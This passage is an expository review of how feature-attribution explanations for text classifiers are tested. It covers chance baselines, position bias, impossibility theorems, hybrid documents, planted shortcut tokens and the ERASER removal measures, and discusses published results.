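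Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a successor from 2024, on each dataset with ten different random seeds. As intended, the classifiers performed at about chance level. They then applied six explanation methods: LIME, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens, gradients, integrated gradients, and each of those last two multiplied by the input. For each test sequence, they recorded the token with the highest attribution. Position and token type carry no information about the class, so an unbiased method should select each position about equally often, and each token type about equally often.

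The methods had clear preferences instead. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the selections deviated from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without any overlap. These are the averages over the six methods, with the ten runs pooled:

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
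|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Periods and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The newer model had less position bias on two datasets but more bias towards particular tokens on all three. Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most cases. With ModernBERT on sequences of periods and commas, their distance was 0.66, and they heavily favoured the first position. On the same sequences, integrated gradients selected positions more evenly but selected periods more often than commas.

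To rule out noise, Kamp and colleagues simulated explanations that chose positions at random. They drew ten sets of 1,000 selections, measured how much the sets differed from one another, and repeated this a thousand times. The real explanations differed more between seeds than these simulations in every combination of model, method and dataset (p < 0.05), so uniformly random selection cannot explain them. The test does not show that each method has one fixed preference, because the larger differences also mean that the preferred positions changed between training runs.

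It is harder to tell whether the bias comes from the method or the classifier. A network that has learned nothing useful may still respond more strongly to the first token than to the others, and an explanation that shows this would be faithful. Kamp and colleagues argue that because the methods disagree about the same trained networks, at least some of them must add their own bias. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choices differed most from the other five's was also furthest from an even spread of positions. They see this as a sign that outlying explanations are more likely to be biased. But methods can also disagree because they measure different quantities, so the argument is suggestive rather than conclusive.

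Two common automatic measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not detect the problem. Sufficiency is the fall in a class's probability when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when they are removed. On the punctuation sequences, both stayed close to zero for all methods, including the heavily biased plain gradients. The classifiers had no signal to rely on, so keeping or deleting one token barely changed their output.

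The bias also occurs with classifiers that perform well. In a follow-up, Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and both reached F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible sentence orders. If the same sentence decides the prediction in every order, the top-ranked word should fall in the first, second and third positions equally often. With BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. With ModernBERT, it was spread more evenly overall. BERT may really have relied more on late sentences, so here too the explanations could be partly right.

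A method's preference for certain word positions matters when choosing a random baseline. Suppose a method always selects words near the beginning of an abstract, where the first sentence usually names the subject. It would then beat uniformly random words without using any information about the classifier. The method would also have to beat a stricter baseline that chooses words at random but with the same distribution of positions as the method.

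### What attributions cannot guarantee

An explanation method that satisfies attractive mathematical conditions still needs to be tested against chance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most popular conditions do not guarantee that a method beats chance on an important kind of question, namely how the model's output would change if a feature of the input changed slightly. Someone denied a loan asks this kind of question when they want to know whether a higher income would help.

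The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to the difference in output from the reference input, here with an average if there are several reference inputs:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\left[f(x')\right]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature j and $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs. Linearity, in the paper's sense, applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature. It requires each feature to get the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values, as used in SHAP, and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

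The set-up also assumes that the reference inputs lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second requirement.

An example with one feature conveys the idea of the proof. Let the input be $x=1$ and the reference input 0, and compare two models:

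$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le \tfrac12\\ 3-2x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The models f and g both return 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, so a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method, every input and every pair of local behaviours that the user may want to distinguish.

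"Random guessing" therefore has a precise meaning here that has nothing to do with randomly selected words. The user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly detects the second behaviour, and specificity is the probability that they correctly recognise the first, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

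$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution scores 0.5 on both measures, for a total of 1. Always giving the same answer also totals 1, with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

This guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, so attributions may still be informative about the models people actually train. For linear models, most attribution methods describe the behaviour correctly. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is linear but generally not complete. The gradient correctly shows how the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. The theorem's limits also may not apply to a user with additional knowledge about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues examined how much the worst case matters in practice. For a simple family of curves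 with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution points in the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on images.

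None of these experiments used text, and the theorem applies less directly to text. It covers features with a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem also requires at least some reference inputs to lie outside the region in question, whereas deleting a word moves its embedding all the way to the reference if the reference stands for a missing word. So the result does not prove that Shapley values are useless for predicting the effect of deleting a word. It applies more directly to how a slight change in wording would affect the prediction, if one treats that change as a small movement of the embeddings.

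As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose to query the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether an output that is currently zero reacts to small changes in a feature. They draw n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its current value, run the model on each, and conclude that it reacts if any output exceeds a threshold ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, this procedure never raises a false alarm for a model that does not react, and it detects a reaction larger than ε with a probability of at least

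$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, four times the 5,000 samples Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used for each LIME explanation. But someone who only wants to know whether one phrase affected a prediction can try a handful of replacements and compare the outputs.

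## Tests in which the decisive words are known

Randomly labelled training data produce a task in which no word should receive a high attribution. Researchers can also arrange the texts or the training data so that they know which words must have determined a prediction, then check whether an explanation method ranks those words at the top. This only works if the classifier relied on the intended words, because otherwise a faithful explanation would count as a mistake.

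### Hybrid documents

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) built test documents from sentences that belong to different classes. They first trained networks on ordinary texts, either to assign posts to one of 20 newsgroups or to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Then they split the test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. One of these hybrid documents might contain two sentences about Middle East politics, one about electronics and seven about other subjects.

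If a network assigns this document to the newsgroup on Middle East politics, the strongest evidence should be in one of the two sentences from that newsgroup. An explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from one of them:

$$\text{hit}(x)=\mathbb{1}\left[y_{t^*}=f(x)\right],\qquad t^*=\arg\max_t\ \phi_t$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $\phi_t$ is the attribution of word t for that class, and $y_t$ is the class of the text that word t came from. A method's accuracy is the proportion of documents with a hit. Poerner and colleagues left out documents whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences. These made up 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the reviews.

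A random word is a hit if it happens to come from a sentence of the predicted class. Suppose all ten sentences are equally long, six come from positive reviews, and the network predicts "positive". A random word then hits 60% of the time. More generally, let X be the number of positive sentences, let each sentence be positive or negative with equal probability, and suppose the network always predicts the class with more sentences. The chance level is then

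$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X,\,10-X)\right]}{10}\approx 0.62$$

The random baseline in the experiment scored a little higher, at 66% to 70%, possibly because long sentences influence the prediction more and also contain more of the words. With 20 newsgroups, the random baseline scored only 19% to 22%.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the five networks. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. "Gradient length" is the length of a word's gradient vector. "Hiding one word" means replacing a word's embedding with zeros and recording the fall in the class score. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues introduced. It queries the network with 3,000 sequences of one to six consecutive words from the text.

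| Method | Reviews, GRU | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, CNN | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 91 | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 94 | 87 | 82 | 78 | 89 |
| LRP | 92 | 91 | 86 | 82 | 79 | 89 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 85 | 87 | 81 | 60 | 89 |
| Gradient × embedding | 88 | 81 | 86 | 79 | 59 | 89 |
| Hiding one word | 80 | 74 | 61 | 78 | 60 | 82 |
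| Gradient length | 61 | 67 | 68 | 45 | 25 | 79 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 66 | 20 | 22 | 21 |

Most of the review scores look better than they are because chance accuracy is higher on reviews than on newsgroups. With the GRU, LRP's accuracy was 92% on reviews and 82% on newsgroups, but it covered 74% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on reviews and 78% on newsgroups. Gradient length did worse than a random word on reviews with both recurrent networks. Because a length is never negative, this method does not distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it, and a hybrid document contains much of both. Methods therefore do better on this test if their evidence is class-discriminative, meaning that it points to the predicted class and not to the others.

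Hiding one word also did worse than chance on reviews with the CNN, probably because ten sentences often contain several words that are each enough for the prediction. LRP and the product of gradient and embedding had the same accuracy with the CNN because they are almost mathematically equivalent in a network whose only non-linear function is ReLU.

The results also depended on which model output was explained. The table shows results for the score of the predicted class before the softmax. When Poerner and colleagues instead explained the probability, which also reflects the score for the other class, the result for integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% for the CNN on reviews.

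The review a sentence comes from is only a rough guide to the sentence's sentiment, since a positive review may include a complaint and will usually include neutral sentences. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise caution about the absolute accuracies but consider comparisons between methods valid. This seems reasonable if such sentences lower every method's accuracy by about the same amount. But a method that is unusually good at finding the one sentence of praise in a negative review would lose more accuracy than the others.

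### Subject–verb agreement

In the hybrid documents, a few words are enough for a good prediction. Poerner and colleagues also designed a test for predictions that depend on the structure of a whole sentence. They trained recurrent networks to read the words before a verb in English Wikipedia sentences and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the next word is "encourages", which is singular because "link" is. The nearer noun, "editor", is also singular but does not determine the verb's form. If the network predicts correctly, the explanation method should rank the subject highest.

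These are the percentages of correct predictions for which it was. The quasi-GRU and quasi-LSTM combine a convolution with a simpler form of recurrent memory.

| Method | GRU | Quasi-GRU | LSTM | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 90 | 85 | 91 |
| LRP | 90 | 90 | 86 | 91 |
| Hiding one word | 91 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 90 | 87 | 78 | 84 |
| Gradient × embedding | 81 | 62 | 73 | 56 |
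| LIMSSE | 62 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
| Gradient length | 48 | 23 | 63 | 19 |
| Word just before the verb | 66 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Random word | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Always naming the last word before the verb was right in about two-thirds of cases. LIMSSE did no better than this rule, which uses no information about the network, though it would look successful if compared only with the random baseline. LIMSSE had been the best method for hybrid documents in most cases. It fails here because it only queries the network with six words or fewer, and the subject can be further than that from the verb.

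The networks' errors also provide a test. If a network wrongly predicts a plural verb, something in the sentence presumably suggested a plural, so Poerner and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked word was a noun with the predicted number. LRP's top-ranked word was such a noun in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 21% to 27% for the word just before the verb and 12% to 13% for a random word. Some of the misses may be faithful explanations. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but it counts as a miss because it is not a noun.

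### Planted shortcuts

With natural sentences, the experimenter can only assume which words the network used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made this assumption much safer by planting words in the training data. They were interested in shortcuts, which are rules that predict the class in the training data but would not hold on somewhat different texts. For example, earlier researchers had found that sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut:

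- Single token: one artificial token always indicates class 0, and another always indicates class 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the class only if a further artificial token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the class.

They copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label to the one the shortcut required. These examples enlarged the dataset by 20%, so the classifier still had to learn the original task. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single artificial tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged. As a result, one token alone was not enough to predict the class, and artificial tokens also occurred outside the synthetic examples.

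Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so nothing else in them helped to predict the label. Accuracy on the original test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

To score a method, Bastings and colleagues counted how many of the k shortcut tokens were among the k top-ranked tokens. With $S(x)$ for the set of shortcut tokens in text x and D for the test set, the precision is

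$$P@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\left|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap S(x)\right|}{k}$$

In a text of n tokens, a random ranking has an expected precision of k/n. For 20 tokens that is 0.05 with one shortcut token and 0.10 with two. The random baseline did score 0.06 and 0.10 on single sentences from film reviews, which averaged 20 tokens. On full film reviews, which are about ten times longer, it scored 0.01 or less. These are the precisions on the single sentences for an LSTM and for BERT:

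| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

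The ranking of the methods almost reversed between the two networks. With BERT, gradient length found nearly all shortcut tokens, while the product of gradient and embedding missed most of the single-token shortcuts. With the LSTM, the product was perfect on single-token shortcuts and much better than gradient length on two-token ones. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its connections let information skip layers, but they did not test this.

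Gradient length's success with BERT also contrasts with its poor results on hybrid documents. Both the networks and the tasks differed. A planted token overrides everything else in the text, so a method can find it just by measuring which token the output is most sensitive to. In a hybrid document, the strongest word for another class may influence the output as much as the strongest word for the predicted class, and only a method that tracks signs can distinguish them.

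Good results on a simple shortcut did not carry over to more complicated ones. On full film reviews with the LSTM, the product of gradient and embedding had a precision of 1.00 for the single-token shortcut and 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut. To find both tokens of the second shortcut, a reader would have to go down to rank 212 on average, compared with 161 in a random ranking. This suggests that the method often treated one of the two tokens as counter-evidence. Two-token shortcuts challenge the assumption that words contribute independently, because neither token means anything without the other. Even a ranking with both tokens at the top does not show that they only work together.

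A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing the all-zero reference input with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, raised the precision of integrated gradients on single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered precision with BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think a choice like this explains why another group found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in BERT. They trained each network only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

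A test can also use words known to be irrelevant. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), the researchers insert nonsense into a prompt and check that the nonsense gets an attribution close to zero. They compare this figure with random attributions between 0 and 1, which would average 0.5 if they were evenly spread. A method that gave every part of the prompt zero would get a perfect score, so this test is best combined with one for words that did matter.

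### Sentence pairs with a known edit

Researchers can also edit a sentence after training, rather than plant words before it, and check whether the explanation reflects the edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in sentiment. For some pairs they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and for others they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence.

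Xie and Al-Moubayed ranked internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, rather than words. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of mostly zero values. They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from these features and used SHAP to attribute its predictions to them. A good explanation of the edited sentence should give high attributions to the features that the edit changed.

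The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Chance is 0.5. For added clauses, SHAP scored 0.792, compared with 0.610 for a ranking by the classifier's weights alone. For deleted words, it scored 0.520, hardly better than chance. Yet in 77% of these pairs, the deletion shifted GPT-2's probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. Word highlighting has a similar but more obvious problem, because it cannot highlight a word that has been deleted.

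A high score in such a test can be an artefact. If SHAP used the original sentence as its reference input, its attributions would automatically be proportional to the change, so Xie and Al-Moubayed used ordinary training sentences as the reference instead.

They also switched features off or strengthened them and measured how GPT-2's output changed. With a small neural network as the classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28. This weakens the argument by Kamp and colleagues that a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be biased, since methods can also agree and all be wrong. The weaker correlation with the effects may be partly because the attributions explained the small classifier, while the effects were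 measured on GPT-2 itself.

### Answers from a known passage

Researchers can run a similar test on question-answering language models without retraining them. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, it must have taken the second answer from the passage.

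Sun and colleagues tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters, using either one passage or two. They scored each explanation by the reciprocal of the answer's rank among the highlighted tokens, so rank 1 earns 1 and rank 4 earns 0.25, and averaged the results. For a random ranking of n tokens, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r}$$

which is about 0.05 for a passage of 100 tokens. With one contradictory passage, integrated gradients had a median score of 0.310 across models and datasets, and replacing one token at a time had 0.175. The best method, at 0.345, was MechLight, which Sun and colleagues developed. It finds the attention component that most favours the given answer over its rival and highlights the tokens that this component attends to.

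An explanation method can find the answer token without showing where the answer came from. When Sun and colleagues tried to predict from the five highest attributions whether a model had used the passage or its memory, integrated gradients removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. With two long passages, all methods had a position bias. Integrated gradients and token replacement favoured the later passage, while MechLight and a plain attention method favoured the earlier one, and swapping the passages did not change this pattern. Sun and colleagues did not determine how much of the bias comes from the models themselves.

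The passage is a safer standard here than the answer token. In a sample of failures, the explanations often highlighted names or descriptions next to the answer, and some of these may have helped the model locate it. In those cases, highlighting them was not a mistake.

### Words marked by people

Another approach is to ask people which words matter. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked two physicians and two electrical engineers to highlight the words a reader would need to recognise the topic of newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics. The markings do not depend on any particular explanation, so researchers can reuse them to test new methods. Mohseni and Ragan hoped that methods would come to match the markings more closely.

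But the experts marked the words that tell a person the topic, which may not be the words the classifier used. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network has probably learned to treat the name as evidence for electronics. LRP highlighted it and the expert did not, so LRP loses credit under this criterion for what is probably a correct account of the network. Relying on the name is a fault in the network, because it will not help classify posts by other people, and revealing such faults is one of the main reasons to explain a classifier.

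Agreement with human markings therefore measures plausibility. A mismatch can mean that the method misdescribes the classifier or that the classifier relies on the wrong words, and the score alone cannot show which. Sarpong and Commey report that on ERASER, a collection of language tasks with human-marked evidence, methods that do well on automatic measures often miss the words people marked.

Human markings are still informative when the classifier has mostly learned sensible things. Poerner and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked word was one the experts had marked, using only posts that the network classified correctly. LIMSSE scored 76% to 85% and LRP 72% to 85%, depending on the network, compared with 6% to 9% for a random word. Both methods had also done well on hybrid documents. With the LSTM, the product of gradient and embedding scored only 14%. LRP scored 74% on the same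 network, so what the network learned is unlikely to explain the low score.

### Whether planted signals are too easy to find

The main objection to planted shortcuts is that they don't resemble natural evidence. An artificial token never occurs in ordinary text and always determines the class. In a real review, the evidence is usually weaker, spread over many words and partly contradictory. A method might therefore find every planted token and still rank the words of an ordinary review badly.

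Bastings and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their classifiers had to learn the real task along with the shortcut, and the artificial tokens also appeared in texts where they meant nothing. In a further experiment, they tested only on texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, so the rest of the text was evidence for the other class. The results were very similar. They also argue that real shortcuts, such as numerical ratings in reviews, are much like the planted ones.

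These replies are convincing if the purpose is to find shortcuts. They are less convincing as grounds for trusting a method on ordinary evidence, because some methods that were perfect on one planted token failed on two. A strong signal can also make the test harder for gradient methods, because a planted token can make a network so confident that its output barely changes with small changes in the input. A gradient method that misses a planted token could conceivably do better on a less one-sided text.

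Hybrid documents and the agreement test avoid the objection because they use only natural words, but it is less certain which words decided the prediction. A developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut can plant a similar one in a copy of their own training data, retrain the classifier, and see which explanation method finds it, without having to settle the general question.

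## Tests that remove or keep the selected words

Planted words only help if someone trains a classifier on them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two measures that missed the biased explanations of unsolvable tasks, are cheaper because they work with any classifier that returns probabilities. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a text x and a set of selected words R:

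$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here p is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the whole text, $x_R$ is the text reduced to the selected words, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. A good selection has low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should support the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them should lower p. The name "sufficiency" is awkward, since the words suffice when the value is close to zero. Both measures can be negative, because removing words sometimes raises p.

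### A review with two reasons

Suppose a classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0.10 otherwise. One review contains both words.

| Selected words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "the" | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "excellent", "superb" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
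| The whole review | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

If a text contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for the classifier's prediction, selecting only "excellent" gives perfect sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness. This is because "superb" still supports the prediction after "excellent" is removed. Selecting only "the" gives the same comprehensiveness. So when a text contains two reasons that are each enough, comprehensiveness does not distinguish either one alone from an irrelevant word.

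Sufficiency has the opposite weakness. A second classifier might return 0.95 if a review contains both "not" and "disappointed", and 0.10 otherwise. Selecting either word alone would then give the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness, both 0.85.

Selections must be of equal size here too, because selecting the whole review gives a perfect score on both measures without explaining anything, as the last row of the first table shows.

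### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER has seven datasets, whose texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical articles averaging 4,761. To compare methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averaged the results. They tested attention weights, simple gradients and LIME, along with random attributions averaged over ten runs.

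The table shows three of the datasets. In FEVER, the classifier decides whether a source supports or refutes a claim. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier combined BERT with an LSTM.

| Method | Film reviews, suff. | Film reviews, comp. | FEVER, suff. | FEVER, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
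| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.014 | 0.212 | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| Gradient | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.059 | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.037 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.487 | 0.081 |

Lower sufficiency scores are better. On e-SNLI, LIME scored 0.389, compared with 0.487 for random tokens. Attention scored 0.122 on FEVER, but random tokens scored the same, so attention did no better than chance there. On e-SNLI, attention was worse than random. LIME was the only one of the three methods that beat random attributions on both measures in all seven datasets.

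LIME may have an advantage in these tests that has little to do with faithfulness, because it also works by deleting words and recording the classifier's probabilities.

Comprehensiveness hardly distinguished the methods on two datasets, one of medical articles and one of yes/no questions. The classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.43 and 0.47, and no method reached a comprehensiveness above 0.05. As with the unsolvable tasks, the classifiers used little evidence from the text, so removing words had little effect on their predictions.

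### Five properties instead of one

A year later, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured faithfulness across a whole test set. They masked 10% of the tokens in every text, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, always starting with the highest attributions. The score is the area under the curve of

$$P\left(M(X^{0})\right)-P\left(M(X^{i})\right),\qquad i=0,10,\dots,100$$

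where $X^{i}$ is the test set with i% of the tokens masked, M is the classifier and P is a measure of its performance. A fall in probability that leaves the predicted class unchanged has no effect on this score, whereas it would raise comprehensiveness.

Atanasova and colleagues measured four other properties. Two were how well the attributions agree with words that people had marked and how well they predict the classifier's confidence. The other two were forms of consistency. Explanations should be similar when two models process a text similarly, and when one model processes two texts similarly. The researchers judged how similar the processing was by comparing activations inside the networks, and they included untrained networks so that some pairs would be very different.

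They applied nine variants of six methods to a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using datasets of e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. The table gives some of the results for BERT, each averaged over all five properties after scaling them from 0 to 1. "Length" and "mean" are two ways to turn each word's vector into one number.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
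| Gradient, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Hiding one word | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Gradient × embedding, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Four of the nine variants scored below random attributions on film reviews with BERT. Across all three networks and three datasets, seven of the 81 combinations scored below random, all on film reviews. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, compared with 27 for e-SNLI and 21 for tweets. Each score combines five properties, so a score below random does not show that a method's explanations were less faithful than random ones.

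Gradient methods scored highest on faithfulness. LIME, Shapley values and hiding one word did best at predicting confidence. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because these methods are computed from changes in confidence.

LIME scored better than gradients on ERASER's two removal measures, but gradients scored better on a third measure in a study published a year later. The two studies used different classifiers. ERASER deleted words and measured the change in the classifier's probabilities, while the later study masked words and measured the change in its performance. Sarpong and Commey report similar conflicts between evaluations on the same benchmarks.

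### Single words, word pairs and phrases

Both studies ranked single tokens. In a paper that preceded their work on contradictory passages, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, asked whether other units would explain a prediction better. They used FEVER and SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, in which the classifier has to relate two texts to each other. Take the sentences "A man sleeps on a bench" and "A man runs", which contradict each other. An explanation could consist of

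- single tokens, such as "sleeps";
- token pairs with one token from each text, such as "sleeps" and "runs";
- span pairs, such as "sleeps on a bench" and "runs".

Sun and colleagues derived each type from Shapley values, from attention and from integrated gradients. For span pairs, they treated the tokens as points in a network, with links weighted by how strongly the tokens interacted. They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard way to find clusters in networks, to group tokens that interacted strongly. Neighbouring tokens in a group formed a span. They calculated each span pair's score from the scores of the token pairs inside it.

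The classifiers were BERT and BART, two early transformers. Two datasets, two classifiers and three ways to compute attributions gave 12 comparisons between the types for each property.

A single span pair can contain more words than several single tokens, so Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the highest-ranked span pairs and then selected single tokens, or token pairs, until they had the same number. The random baseline also matched the average number of tokens.

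The paper's versions of the removal measures depend on whether the predicted class changes, not on how far its probability falls. Comprehensiveness rises if the class changes when the selected tokens are masked, and a selection is sufficient if the class stays the same when everything else is masked. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 therefore affects neither score, because the predicted class is still the same. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a higher sufficiency score is better. Its formula adds a point for an unchanged prediction, but its charts are labelled "the lower the better".

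The table shows how many of the 12 comparisons each type won. The paper states the first two rows, and the others follow from its detailed results.

| Property | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | at most 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human-marked tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

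Span pairs probably lost on comprehensiveness because they use part of their word limit on words such as "on a", which make the phrase readable but contribute little to the prediction. Span pairs and single tokens still always beat random tokens on this measure, but token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did not. Span pairs won the most comparisons on sufficiency, but neither kind of pair reliably beat random selection on FEVER. Single tokens consistently beat random selection on sufficiency.

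The third row also looks different when compared with the random baseline. In ten of 12 cases, single tokens agreed with the human markings less than randomly chosen tokens did. Span pairs beat their own baseline in only seven. That baseline was higher than the one for single tokens in three of the four combinations of dataset and classifier. On FEVER with BERT, for example, random spans scored 67.5 and random single tokens 63.1. Some of the spans' advantage therefore comes from selecting phrases instead of single tokens, regardless of which phrases are selected.

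To measure simulatability, Sun and colleagues trained a simulator with the same architecture as the classifier to predict the classifier's answers. One version received the text with the selected words marked, and another received only the text. The score is the first version's improvement in F1 over the second. Marking span pairs raised F1 by up to 7.9 percentage points, but the largest gain in the tables, 8.3 points, came from marking single tokens. The paper's text reports nine wins for span pairs, but its tables show ten.

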